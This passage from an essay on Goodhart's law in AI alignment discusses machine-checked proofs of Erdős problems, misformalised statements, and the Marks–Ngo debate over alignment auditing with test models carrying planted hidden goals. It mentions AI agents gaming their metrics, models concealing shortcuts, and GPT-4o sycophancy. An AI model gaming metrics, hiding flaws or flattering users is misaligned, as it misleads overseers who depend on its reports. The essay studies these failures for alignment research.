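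Sometimes nobody can be sure what the intended problem was. Aristotle also proved Erdős problem 124. Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) records Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, confirming that the proof was correct. But Erdős had published two versions of the problem, and the AI had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and written it down wrongly.

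A program that checks proofs comes about as close as possible to applying a target literally and without error, so the fault in these cases was in the wording, not the check. Problem 728 also resembles extremal Goodhart, because the literal and intended questions match for the values people had in mind but differ when a and b are large.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and presents machine-checked proofs as the remedy. Such proofs prevent the failures that come from bad reasoning. But as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes, a program that accepts a proof has compared it only with the encoded statement, which may not be a faithful version of the problem. People therefore still read the encoded statements. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, one author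 reviewed every statement that an automated system had translated.

Formal statements of mathematical problems usually match what was intended. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that were unfaithful, but only 3 of those made the problem easier than intended. Mathematicians have advantages that alignment researchers lack, though. Their statements are often only a few lines long, and a suspiciously short proof is a sign that something is wrong. Proving a theorem from a definition of deception would be what Bowkis and colleagues call a crisp task, but deciding whether the definition captures deception would remain a fuzzy one.

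Two of the project's practices would carry over. More than 2,000 of its statements are simple tests that check whether a new definition behaves as expected in cases where people know the answer. The team also regularly runs AI provers on the statements, and the proofs they find mostly reveal misformalisations. Similarly, before anyone used a definition of deception as a target, agents could try to build a plainly deceptive model that the definition doesn't count as deceptive.

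### The four forms after a correct definition

Suppose someone did find the right definition of deception. Its effect on each form of Goodhart's law would depend on how people measured and applied it:

| Form | With exact measurement | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Disappears, because there is no noise | Survives wherever people estimate the quantity from a sample |
| Extremal | Disappears, because the definition holds at every level | Returns if the instrument or an assumption fails in unusual cases |
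| Causal | Disappears, because the agent has to change the quantity itself | Returns if the agent changes only the measurement |
| Adversarial | Has no loophole in the definition to exploit | Survives if the agent can tamper with the measurement or use something the model leaves out |

The radio example illustrates the first row. Suppose an agent tries 150 designs that each leak 0.001 bits per signal, and estimates each design's leak from 1,000 two-valued signals. The lowest estimate will usually be below a millionth of a bit, so the agent would report a leak more than a thousand times too small even though it was minimising the right quantity.

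A correct definition fixes the wording of the target, but people still need a good way to check whether the work meets it. For example, an exact definition of "shortcut" would not have helped in Google's training run, because the penalty there was for admitting to shortcuts.

### Making alignment auditing a matter of numbers

Some researchers would rather improve the measurements than wait for definitions. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) notes that people who design model architectures or learning algorithms know what they are trying to improve and can tell whether they are succeeding, while alignment researchers often struggle to explain either. He thinks this makes it hard to train newcomers or decide which approaches deserve investment, and leaves the field dependent on the opinions of a few prominent people.

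Marks's proposal concerns *alignment auditing*, or investigating a model for hidden goals or bad habits. Researchers would build test models with known flaws, have an AI agent try to discover them, and develop tools that raise the agent's success rate. For example, people who work on comparing two versions of a model now aim to "tell you how two models are different". Marks would have them give their tool to an auditing agent and measure whether it helps the agent discover more often that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave more widely.

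His team at Anthropic had already run a trial of this kind, giving auditing agents different sets of tools. The team found that tools for reading a model's internal states and a search engine for its training data seemed to help most.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argues that the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory or special relativity would solve. If physicists had chosen a number to improve after Galileo, he says, they would have missed most of the progress that followed. He wants junior researchers to aim to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

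Marks agrees about bad metrics but says critics should judge the particular one he is proposing on its merits. He also thinks that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight, as physicists did in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He says Ngo's argument would count against setting researchers any concrete problem, with or without a numerical metric.

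Marks seems right that this metric is better than most. The people who build a test model know its flaw, so they can tell whether an audit has found it, whereas nobody knows the right answer in advance for an honesty score. The metric's weakness is its test models. The only good one available for open-ended audits had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and its builders had planted the flaw partly by training the model on documents that more or less describe it. An auditor who finds one of those documents has nearly identified the flaw, which may be one reason the search engine did so well. A flaw that arose by accident would come with no such documents.

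Two other researchers raised doubts about the test models in their replies. Ryan Greenblatt worries that the models' misalignment will differ from the most dangerous kinds, partly because current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simple questioning works too well on them. Fabien Roger expects most tools to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given test model. If so, a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% matters less than finding a flaw that no existing tool can detect.

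Marks is also reassured that researchers elsewhere in machine learning could game their metrics but mostly don't. This is weaker evidence about automated researchers, since the agents in the weak-to-strong study gamed their metrics in four ways. Using several unrelated test models would help, as using several benchmarks did in the study of ten faults.

Marks wants to add flaws that nobody planted, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o. Researchers could then see whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also find natural ones. But somebody would already have noticed every natural flaw on the list, so a tool could find them all and still miss the kind that people fail to notice.
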